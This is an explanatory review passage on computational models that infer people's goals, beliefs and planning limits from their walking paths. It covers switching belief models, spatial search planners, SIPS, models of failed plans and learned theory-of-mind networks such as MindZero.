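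A model can predict someone's steps well while being wrong about what they know. Some participants who could not see the exit colours went straight to the correct exit by luck, and the true-belief model predicted their steps very well because it assumes knowledge they did not have. Pöppel and Kopp accept that the switching model will select false assumptions in such cases because those assumptions fit the behaviour.

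We can work out how often this happened from the ties between models. For people who could not see the exit colours, the switching model ended on the uncertain-belief model, which matches what they knew, on about 83 per cent of paths. It ended on the true-belief model on 11 per cent and on the True Goal model on 6 per cent. The switching model was therefore fairly accurate by the end of a path, but these percentages are weaker evidence of how early an observer could have recognised a searcher. In one example from 2018, the model switched to the True Goal model before it reached the right one.

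The study shows that a program that started by projecting and then changed its assumptions could describe the walkers well. Pöppel and Kopp designed the program with human surprise in mind, but the study cannot show that people switch models, because nobody watched these walkers and judged their goals.

Observers in the 2019 rating experiment don't seem to have behaved much like the switching model either. Their doubts about an agent's knowledge faded as soon as it headed for another exit, but that change of direction would not cause the switching model to return to the true-belief model. Together, the two studies suggest that an observer who switched would often have predicted those agents better than the real observers did.

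### Working out which parts of the map someone knows

In Pöppel and Kopp's models, a person knows either the whole layout or none of it. Most people in a real building know the route from the entrance to their own office, and perhaps to the canteen, but little else.

*What do you know?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, aims to infer this kind of partial knowledge from a walker's path. The walker is trying to reach a goal in an environment it only partly knows, and it revises its plan as it learns more. A detour that looks careless on the true map may therefore be the best route given what the walker knew at the time.

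A path can show whether a walker knew that a door was locked. Suppose doors A, B and C are all locked. A walker goes three steps out of the way towards A, finds it locked and turns back. The walker then reaches a turning to B, which would be a short cut if it were open, and takes one step past without trying it. The walker never goes near C. Assume that β = 1, that the utility of each step differs by 2 depending on what the walker knew, and that an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the walker knew each door was locked. The observer would then give a probability of 0.998 that the walker did not know A was locked, and 0.88 that the walker knew B was locked. The probability for C stays at 0.5 because the walker would have taken the same steps either way.

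The inference needs a model of how someone plans with an incomplete map. *What do you know?* uses an approximate, optimistic model that still allows for the walker's uncertainty. The free-space assumption is similarly optimistic because it treats every unseen cell as open. Optimism makes the walk to door A informative. A cautious walker who did not know whether the door was locked might have taken the long way round, and an observer could then mistake caution for knowledge.

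The main difficulty is the number of possible maps. If the walker might or might not know about each of 30 doors, there are over a billion states of knowledge, and for each one the observer has to work out the route the walker would have planned, including every change of plan on the way. To reduce this work, the paper estimates the posterior from a sample of possible knowledge states instead of scoring them all. It also uses dynamic graph algorithms, which update existing routes when part of a map changes instead of computing them all again. These algorithms suit the problem well because two states of knowledge that differ by one door will have most of their routes in common, and so will a walker's map before and after the walker finds a door locked.

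The method was effective on both simulated paths and paths from people in an online experiment. The programmer knows what a simulated walker knew, so the simulations can show whether the inference is correct when walkers plan as the model assumes. The human paths test whether people plan that way, but the experimenter knows only what they had the chance to learn. For example, someone who walks towards a door they have already seen locked may have forgotten that it was locked.

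Like the 687 paths, this is evidence about how people walk rather than how observers interpret their routes. A program that can infer what people know from their routes may not work the way an ordinary observer does, and might well be more accurate.

### How people search

All these models need an assumption about how people plan when they don't know where the exit is. The uncertain-belief model averages over walkers who are each sure where it is, so none of them would plan a search. This may be why the model predicted searchers so poorly, even though it was designed for them. It typically gave their next step a probability of only 0.55.

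Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied such searches directly in *Approximate planning in spatial search*. Their participants could see the walls of a maze, but its single exit was hidden under one of the black tiles. The tiles were grouped into rooms, and all the tiles in a room turned over together when the player came within sight of them. Participants knew that every tile was equally likely to hide the exit, and they tried to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. The task resembles the condition in which Pöppel and Kopp hid the exits, except that the rooms differed in size and so in how likely they were to contain the exit.

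A perfect planner chooses the next room by the expected number of steps to the exit:

C = s + p × e + (1 − p) × C′

Here s is the number of steps to a point from which the room is visible, p is the probability that the exit is there, e is the average number of steps from that point to the exit if the exit is in that room, and C′ is the average number of steps the best plan for the remaining rooms takes if it isn't. Kryven and colleagues multiply the last term by a discount γ between 0 and 1 to model people who do not look far ahead. At γ = 1 the planner is perfect, and at γ = 0 it ignores everything after the next room.

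Suppose a small room with 2 tiles is 4 steps to the left, a large room with 6 tiles is 6 steps to the right, and the exit, once visible, is 1 step further. Going left first takes 4 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 11 = 12.5 steps on average, because three times in four the player has to cross back to the other room. Going right first takes 6 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 9.5, so a perfect planner goes right. But if γ is below about 0.45, the return journey gets so little weight that the near room looks better.

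Kryven and colleagues compared planners like these with rules of thumb that never look beyond the next room, such as going to the nearest room or the largest. They fitted each model to some of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. In the first experiment, 116 people searched 40 mazes, most with only two rooms. People's choices at the start of each maze correlated at 0.49 with the perfect planner's predictions. The best discounting planner, which also allowed for errors in judging numbers of tiles, reached 0.81.

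The design somewhat exaggerates the perfect planner's failure. In pilot studies, people had gone to near rooms more often than they should, so Kryven and colleagues built the two-room mazes to bring this out, always putting the larger room further away. A more telling result comes from a maze with two equally distant rooms of six tiles each. One room was compact, so the exit would be at most 2 steps away once the room was open, and the other was long, so it could be 6 steps away. A perfect planner has no preference, since it will have to cross whichever room holds the exit. About 70 per cent of people went to the compact room first, as a planner that discounts the future would.

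The first experiment barely distinguished planning from rules of thumb. The best planning model beat the best rule by 47 points of log-likelihood over about 6,000 choices, so the probability it gave to people's choices was less than 1 per cent higher on average. For the second experiment, Kryven and colleagues therefore made 23 mazes with 4 to 10 rooms in which every first move led to a room of the same size at the same distance. The rules of thumb could not predict which first move a player would choose, but the choice affected what the player could reach afterwards.

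The 100 people in this experiment tended to choose the directions that planning favoured. The advantage of the best planner over the best rule rose to 262 points over about 7,000 choices, or nearly 4 per cent more probability per choice. This time the best-fitting planner distorted probabilities instead of discounting the future, and Kryven and colleagues do not say which model is best overall. Distortion and discounting often predict the same choices, since a person who underrates the difference between a large room and a small one will go to the nearer room too often, as will a person who discounts the future.

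Response times support the idea that people differ in how far they look ahead. People whose choices implied a γ near 1 took about half a second longer over their first move than people with a γ near 0, and made later moves slightly faster. This is consistent with planning more of the route before setting off.

People differed widely in both experiments. *Thinking and Guessing*, an earlier study of the same kind of search by Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, found that the average of everyone's choices was optimal even though individuals varied a lot. A model can therefore describe searchers in general but poorly predict the particular one an observer is watching.

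Consistent with these results, Pöppel and Kopp's searchers tended to go to the nearest unexplored exit. A short-sighted planner would do the same when four exits look the same and are equally likely to be right. The uncertain-belief model might predict those paths considerably better if it used a short-sighted searcher instead of the average of confident walkers.

People who can't see the layout face a harder problem, because they don't know which routes exist. Gordon and Chuang (2021) studied 81 people who had to look around a partly visible environment as well as find a way through it. Looking is part of the search, so an observer could infer something about what a person is trying to find out from where they look, but Pöppel and Kopp's recordings contain only people's steps.

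The kind of planning an observer assumes also affects what they conclude about beliefs. In the two-room example, someone who plans perfectly would go left first only if they thought the probability that the exit was there was above 0.4. An observer who assumes perfect planning and sees someone go left will therefore infer that the person believes the probability is above 0.4. But the person may know that it is 0.25 and not have thought about the walk back.

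## What happens when agents plan badly or the map is large?

A poor plan can mislead an observer about an agent's goal as well as its beliefs. Suppose an agent is at a junction on a campus it knows well. The café is 4 steps to the left through a covered passage, or 10 steps to the right along the main path. The library is 8 steps to the right on the same path. The agent wants coffee but forgets about the passage and goes right. After three steps, an observer who assumes the agent has considered every route gives the library a probability of 0.998, with β = 1 and equal priors.

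If the observer already knows that the agent wants coffee, it misjudges the agent's beliefs instead. After the same three steps, the observer assigns a probability of 0.998 to the agent not knowing about the passage, although the agent may walk through it every day.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* notes that the Boltzmann rule allows only for non-systematic mistakes. The agent here made one mistake in planning and then followed its plan perfectly, but the observer counts three unlikely steps. If the observer instead assumed that one agent in ten forgets the passage and plans without it, the probability it assigned to the library after those steps would be 0.91.

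A separate weakness is the number of possible explanations, which would reach about 73 million for Pöppel and Kopp's full model in a maze with ten exits. Switching between simple models avoids some of this work, and a faster computer would also help, but neither would help if the observer is wrong about how the agent plans.

### Planning in short bursts

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addressed both weaknesses by changing the model of the agent. The agent searches ahead for a while, then walks to the most promising place it has found and searches again from there, rather than working out a complete route before it moves. It also searches again if something unexpected happens.

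The length of each search varies at random, and very short or very long searches are unlikely. With the settings used in most of the tests, the agent explores an average of about 38 states per search. It tends to explore states with a low value of f = c + h, where c is the cost of reaching the state and h is a rough estimate of the remaining distance. The estimate might ignore walls or locked doors, so the agent can walk into a dead end.

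The observer uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which keeps a limited set of weighted hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a goal with a plan the agent might have made to reach it.

1. Draw the goals from the prior and give every hypothesis the same weight.
2. When the agent moves, extend any plan that has run out by simulating another short search.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability of what the observer saw, assuming the agent was following that plan.
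4. Add up the weights for each goal to get its probability.

If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the observer can replace the others with copies of those few. It can then revise some of the copies by trying a goal near the agent's current position or by replanning from about where the agent left the predicted route.

Suppose the observer on the campus has ten hypotheses for each destination, and one of the ten café plans misses the passage. When the agent turns right, the other nine café plans lose almost all their weight. One café plan and ten library plans remain, so the probability of the library is again 0.91. But if each simulated plan has a one-in-ten chance of missing the passage, all ten café plans will find it about 35 per cent of the time. In that case, the observer would be almost certain of the library until a revision made the café plausible again.

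This method saves computation because the observer plans only a few steps at a time, and only for the hypotheses it keeps, instead of solving the whole problem for every goal in advance.

### How SIPS compared with the Boltzmann model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS partly in a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The agent wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths, six of which included a detour or a failure, and judged the goal every six steps. SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model's.

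On one path, the agent picked up a key, found that it needed another and went back. Human and SIPS inferences then switched to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann model still gave the yellow one a high probability. Under that model, agents undo their own steps fairly often, so turning back was only weak evidence about the goal.

Eight people is a small sample. The researchers also set the Boltzmann model's noise parameter at 1 instead of fitting it to people's judgements, which may have made the model's answers vaguer than necessary.

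They also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. The table gives results for Doors, Keys & Gems, which has about 100,000 states, and for a taxi carrying a passenger on a small grid, which has 125. In the last row, the Boltzmann model was given all the paths in advance, which would be impossible for an observer watching live, and it concentrated its calculations on the states along those paths.

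| Task | Method | Correct after three quarters of the path | Seconds before the first step | Average seconds per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | SIPS | 67% | 13.0 | 2.55 |
| Taxi | Boltzmann | 92% | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | SIPS | 74% | 3.3 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | Boltzmann | 33% | 3,326 | 154 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | Boltzmann, paths seen in advance | 80% | 150 | 7.0 |

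On the small grid, the Boltzmann model was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the larger maze, it ran for almost an hour and still did no better than guessing, because its estimates had not settled. When it was given the paths in advance, it identified the right gem slightly more often than SIPS but assigned the true gem a lower average probability (0.42, against 0.61). SIPS's clear advantage in the maze was therefore speed.

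The simulated agents on these paths planned either perfectly or as SIPS assumes. When five people steered through Doors, Keys & Gems instead, SIPS still identified the right gem 79 per cent of the time after three quarters of the path. This supports the planning model as a rough description of how people navigate, but it tests whether the observer recovers a known goal, not how well the model predicts each step.

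SIPS still needs a list of possible goals, which had between 3 and 20 entries in these tests. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the list with goals suggested by what the observer sees. For example, when an agent spells words with lettered blocks, seeing "i" on top of "n" might suggest "pink". The observer then tests the suggested goals by inverse planning. An observer of a maze could likewise draw possible goals from whatever lies ahead of the agent, but might never think of the true goal.

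### Plans that fail

In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent can lock itself out of reaching its goal. Suppose it wants the red gem, which is behind two doors, and it uses its key on the first door instead of collecting two more keys that it will need. It then gets stuck at the second door. A method that assumes agents always reach their goals must infer that the agent wanted something else.

Alanqary and colleagues showed people the path of an agent that planned badly. As soon as the agent opened the first door, people judged that its goal was the red gem, although it could no longer reach that gem. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the agent could get without a key.

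The model in this 2021 study used the short-burst planner and added occasional unintended steps. Over 16 paths, its inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. It matched people's judgements better than the Boltzmann model when the agent locked itself out or had to go back for a key, but slightly worse when the agent merely took a few false steps.

This time the researchers fitted the Boltzmann model's noise parameter, β. The best value was 0.125, the lowest they tried. The model could account for the planning mistakes only if the agent moved almost at random. In a corridor, an agent with β = 0.125 steps towards its goal only 56 per cent of the time.

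A second experiment, with the lettered blocks, included agents that had temporarily confused their goal. When one agent wanted to spell "pear" but built "paer", people still recognised the intended word, while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The extended model's inferences correlated at 0.86 with the judgements of 27 people. The Boltzmann model also did well on this task's planning mistakes, probably because the agents corrected them within one or two moves. Long detours therefore distinguish the two models much better than short ones.

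People did not always notice the mistakes they allowed for. When Alanqary and colleagues asked at the end of the maze experiment whether the agent had made a mistake, participants spotted 81 per cent of the mistakes that had occurred. In the block experiment, participants correctly described a slip of the hand only 20 per cent of the time.

### Learning how careful an agent is

All these observers use the same settings for every agent. Someone who has watched a colleague wander round the building for weeks would infer little from one wrong turn. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar et al., 2022) gives each agent its own β and preferences, and lets the observer learn both across films.

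Suppose the observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be careful, with β = 1, or careless, with β = 0.2. It watches the agent in a corridor with only one exit, where the goal is obvious, and sees ten steps towards the exit and five away from it. The observer now believes the agent is careless with probability 0.90. If the agent is next placed between a red exit on the left and a blue one on the right and steps left, the observer gives a probability of 0.63 that red is the goal. Without seeing the agent in the corridor, it would have given 0.74.

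The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests computer models on expectations that infants seem to have about agents. A model receives eight films of an agent and must then pick the less plausible of two more. When the agent had behaved inefficiently in the earlier films, the Bayesian model was right 96.6 per cent of the time, and three neural networks were right between 50 and 74 per cent of the time. The Bayesian model scored 99.7 per cent on whether an agent would keep pursuing the object it had preferred, a task on which none of the networks beat chance. The networks did slightly better than the Bayesian model on some simpler subtasks.

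The benchmark's designers decided the right answers, so these scores do not measure how well the models match the judgements of particular observers. The researchers also gave the Bayesian model the rules of the animated world, including how keys and locks work, while the networks had to learn from examples.

### What an agent leaves out of its plan

The agent on the campus planned well enough with the routes it considered, but it had left one out. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer such omissions from behaviour. Their main example is a driver on a grid with patches of ice, traffic cones and parked cars.

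In the model, the driver forms a simplified picture of the road that includes only some of the objects. Including each object takes a little mental effort, so it is best to include only those that affect the journey. The driver also has biases towards noticing or ignoring each kind of object, perhaps from learning to drive somewhere without ice. The driver then follows the best route through this picture. To estimate the biases, the observer considers every possible picture, calculates how probable the observed route would be under each one, and looks for the biases that explain the routes best overall.

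Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 journeys. They estimated the bias about cones well but had more trouble with the one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that nearly every driver takes the cars into account, so a tendency to ignore them rarely shows. Biases with the worst potential consequences may therefore be the hardest to detect.

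The researchers also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behaviour by inferring what the agent finds rewarding and assumes that the agent sees everything. When a driver ignored the ice, this method could explain the route only by adding either a reward for driving on ice or more noise. The resulting imitation was erratic and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The researchers had picked that road layout to show the problem, so we can't infer from it how often the problem arises.

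The same approach worked for 215 simulated drivers in road scenes from a large collection of real traffic recordings. It needed at least 12 minutes of driving data for each driver. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the observer knew the driver's goals and that the driver's picture of the road never changed during a journey. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers or walkers. An observer also cannot tell from the route alone whether a driver overlooked the ice or never knew it was there, since in either case the driver would plan as if the road were clear.

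### Choosing an environment that tells planners apart

An observer can learn more about an agent's planning from some mazes than from others. In the search task from the last section, a far-sighted agent went to the large, distant room first, while a short-sighted agent went first to the small room nearby. If the rooms had been the same size, both agents would have gone to the nearer one first, and an observer would have learned nothing about how far ahead they planned.

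Researchers usually pick such layouts by hand. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, choose them by calculation. They score each environment by its expected information gain:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | D, ξ)]

Here ξ is the environment, θ is the agent's mental characteristics, and D is the behaviour the observer expects to see. H measures uncertainty, so the formula gives how much, on average, watching the agent should reduce the observer's uncertainty about θ.

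They tested this on decision trees rather than mazes. An agent pays to uncover rewards hidden at the branching points, then chooses a path from the root to the end of a branch. The simulated agents planned one, two or three levels ahead and remembered only the last two rewards they had uncovered. In the shallowest tree, which had two levels, the observer identified the planning depth a third of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 60 per cent with three levels and 72 per cent with six.

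Calculating the expected gain exactly is slow because the observer must repeat the whole inference for many imagined sets of behaviour. Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. In the main tests, the network ranked the trees in the same order as the exact calculation, but so did the simple rule "choose the largest tree". The network would be more useful on mazes of similar size but different layout, where no such rule is available.

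The most informative tree was not always the best choice, because shallower trees gave more information per click, which matters when participants get tired. Dubey and colleagues also report that with the shallowest tree, the observer identified one of six kinds of agent perfectly. This is more likely to be because the observer gave every agent the same label than because, as they suggest, simple strategies are easy to recognise in small environments. That tree gave almost no information, and the observer was right about one agent in six overall, as it would be if it used a single label.

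### Learning from recorded walks

The observer models described so far use a hand-written planner. A neural network can instead learn from examples how routes relate to destinations, but it may then predict where people go without representing what they want or believe. Doering and colleagues tried to avoid this by making their network estimate desires and beliefs first.

The network uses ten earlier walks to estimate how much the agent likes each of 24 places, and adds five recent walks to estimate which places the agent thinks are open. If someone stops visiting a favourite café, they may believe it has closed. The final part of the network predicts the destination from only these two sets of estimates and the current path. The network learned from 2,040 simulated walks by 15 agents, with the true desires and beliefs supplied as labels.

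The inverse planner described earlier tracked the same walkers, so it is the natural comparison. Doering and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit on performance because its movement rule closely matched the one that generated the walks.

| Share of the path seen | Learned network | Bayesian inverse planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| Nine tenths | 58.5% | 67.7% |
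| All | 55.6% | 93.1% |

The network was slightly ahead at the halfway point, when the agent's habits matter more than its latest steps. It fell behind near the end, and its predictions got worse when the path included the agent's arrival. The network averages over all the positions on the path, so it gives the last one little weight. An inverse planner avoids this problem because only one destination makes the complete route a short one.

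Estimating beliefs and desires separately lets researchers change one and see how the prediction changes. When Doering and colleagues replaced an agent's desires with a preference for another kind of place, such as places to eat, the probability of that kind of destination rose by 0.14 to 0.34 on average. When they marked the agent's actual destination as closed, its probability fell by only 0.015 for familiar agents and 0.024 for new ones. The smaller drop was only borderline significant after they accounted for many walks by the same agents.

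In the simulation, an agent never sets off for a place it believes is closed, so the correct probability after this edit is zero. The network lowered its probability, but it had hardly learned the rule. Removing the belief estimates altogether changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Those estimates were poor to begin with. They were correct about 76 per cent of the time, whereas assuming that the agent thought every place was open would have been correct about 86 per cent of the time, because false beliefs were rare. The network detected false beliefs better when Doering and colleagues trained it on agents that had many more of them. But real walkers are probably more like the original agents, which were right about most places.

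It is also unclear whether predicting through desires and beliefs reduces accuracy. In the main comparison, the network that did this usually beat a similar one that learned from the same labels but could use the raw walks to predict the destination. In a later check with more training runs, the network that could use the raw walks was more accurate, at 25 per cent against 20.

### Training without labels

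The labels are a more serious obstacle, because recordings of real pedestrians lack them. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence. The places people visit reveal something about their preferences, and a change of route just after a closure is announced suggests that they have heard about it. Such clues are noisy for any one person but might be useful when combined across many people.

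Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, dispense with the labels. They train a language model that can also read images to propose possible mental states, each with a probability, and they reward it when its proposals explain the agent's actions. The reward is:

R = Σ qᵢ × ln[P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ

Here mᵢ is a proposed mental state and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The last term raises the score when the model spreads its probabilities. Suppose the model proposes two equally common goals, and the observed steps have a probability of 0.3 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Leaving out the equal priors, the model would score −1.20 by putting all its probability on the first goal. Its highest possible score is −0.92, which it gets by assigning them 0.75 and 0.25, the probabilities Bayes' rule gives. The model is thus trained to produce Bayesian answers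 without doing the calculation each time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a 10 by 10 grid where a simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured objects together, and a helper has to work out which two and help. Helpers using trained models of two sizes sped up the task by 23.0 and 24.5 per cent, so a task of 100 steps took about 80. Without the training, the same models changed the speed by less than 2 per cent, as did much larger general-purpose models that have since been superseded. Two of those larger models kept switching their guesses about the goal.

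The comparison was not quite fair, because only the trained models' instructions included the hint that the person always picks up the nearer object first. On questions with two possible answers, training multiplied accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5, which means the untrained models had scored below 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may come from learning to read the picture or answer in the right form.

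The best evidence that the method works with real people comes from a household task in which 12 participants moved objects around a simulated flat. They finished 19.7 per cent faster with the trained helper and 2.6 per cent faster with the untrained one. No such study exists for the grid. The person in the grid could see everything, so there were no false beliefs to infer.

MindZero needs no labels, but in the grid it still needs a hand-written planner to calculate how well each goal explains the steps. In 2022, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identified this manual work as the main drawback of explicit models. Somebody has to describe the world and how the agent plans, and the work grows as both descriptions become more realistic. But such models need little or no training and cope well with new situations of the kind they were built for. That makes the work worthwhile for a maze whose rules are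 known, but perhaps not for a city. The learned models have not avoided the work either, since Doering and colleagues' network can choose only among the 24 places somebody listed for it.

For the household task, Zhang and colleagues used another language model instead of a planner to estimate the probability of the actions. This removes most of the hand-building, but it makes the reward depend on that model's assumptions about how people plan. If the model assumes that everyone considers every route, training will reward the observer on the campus for saying "library".
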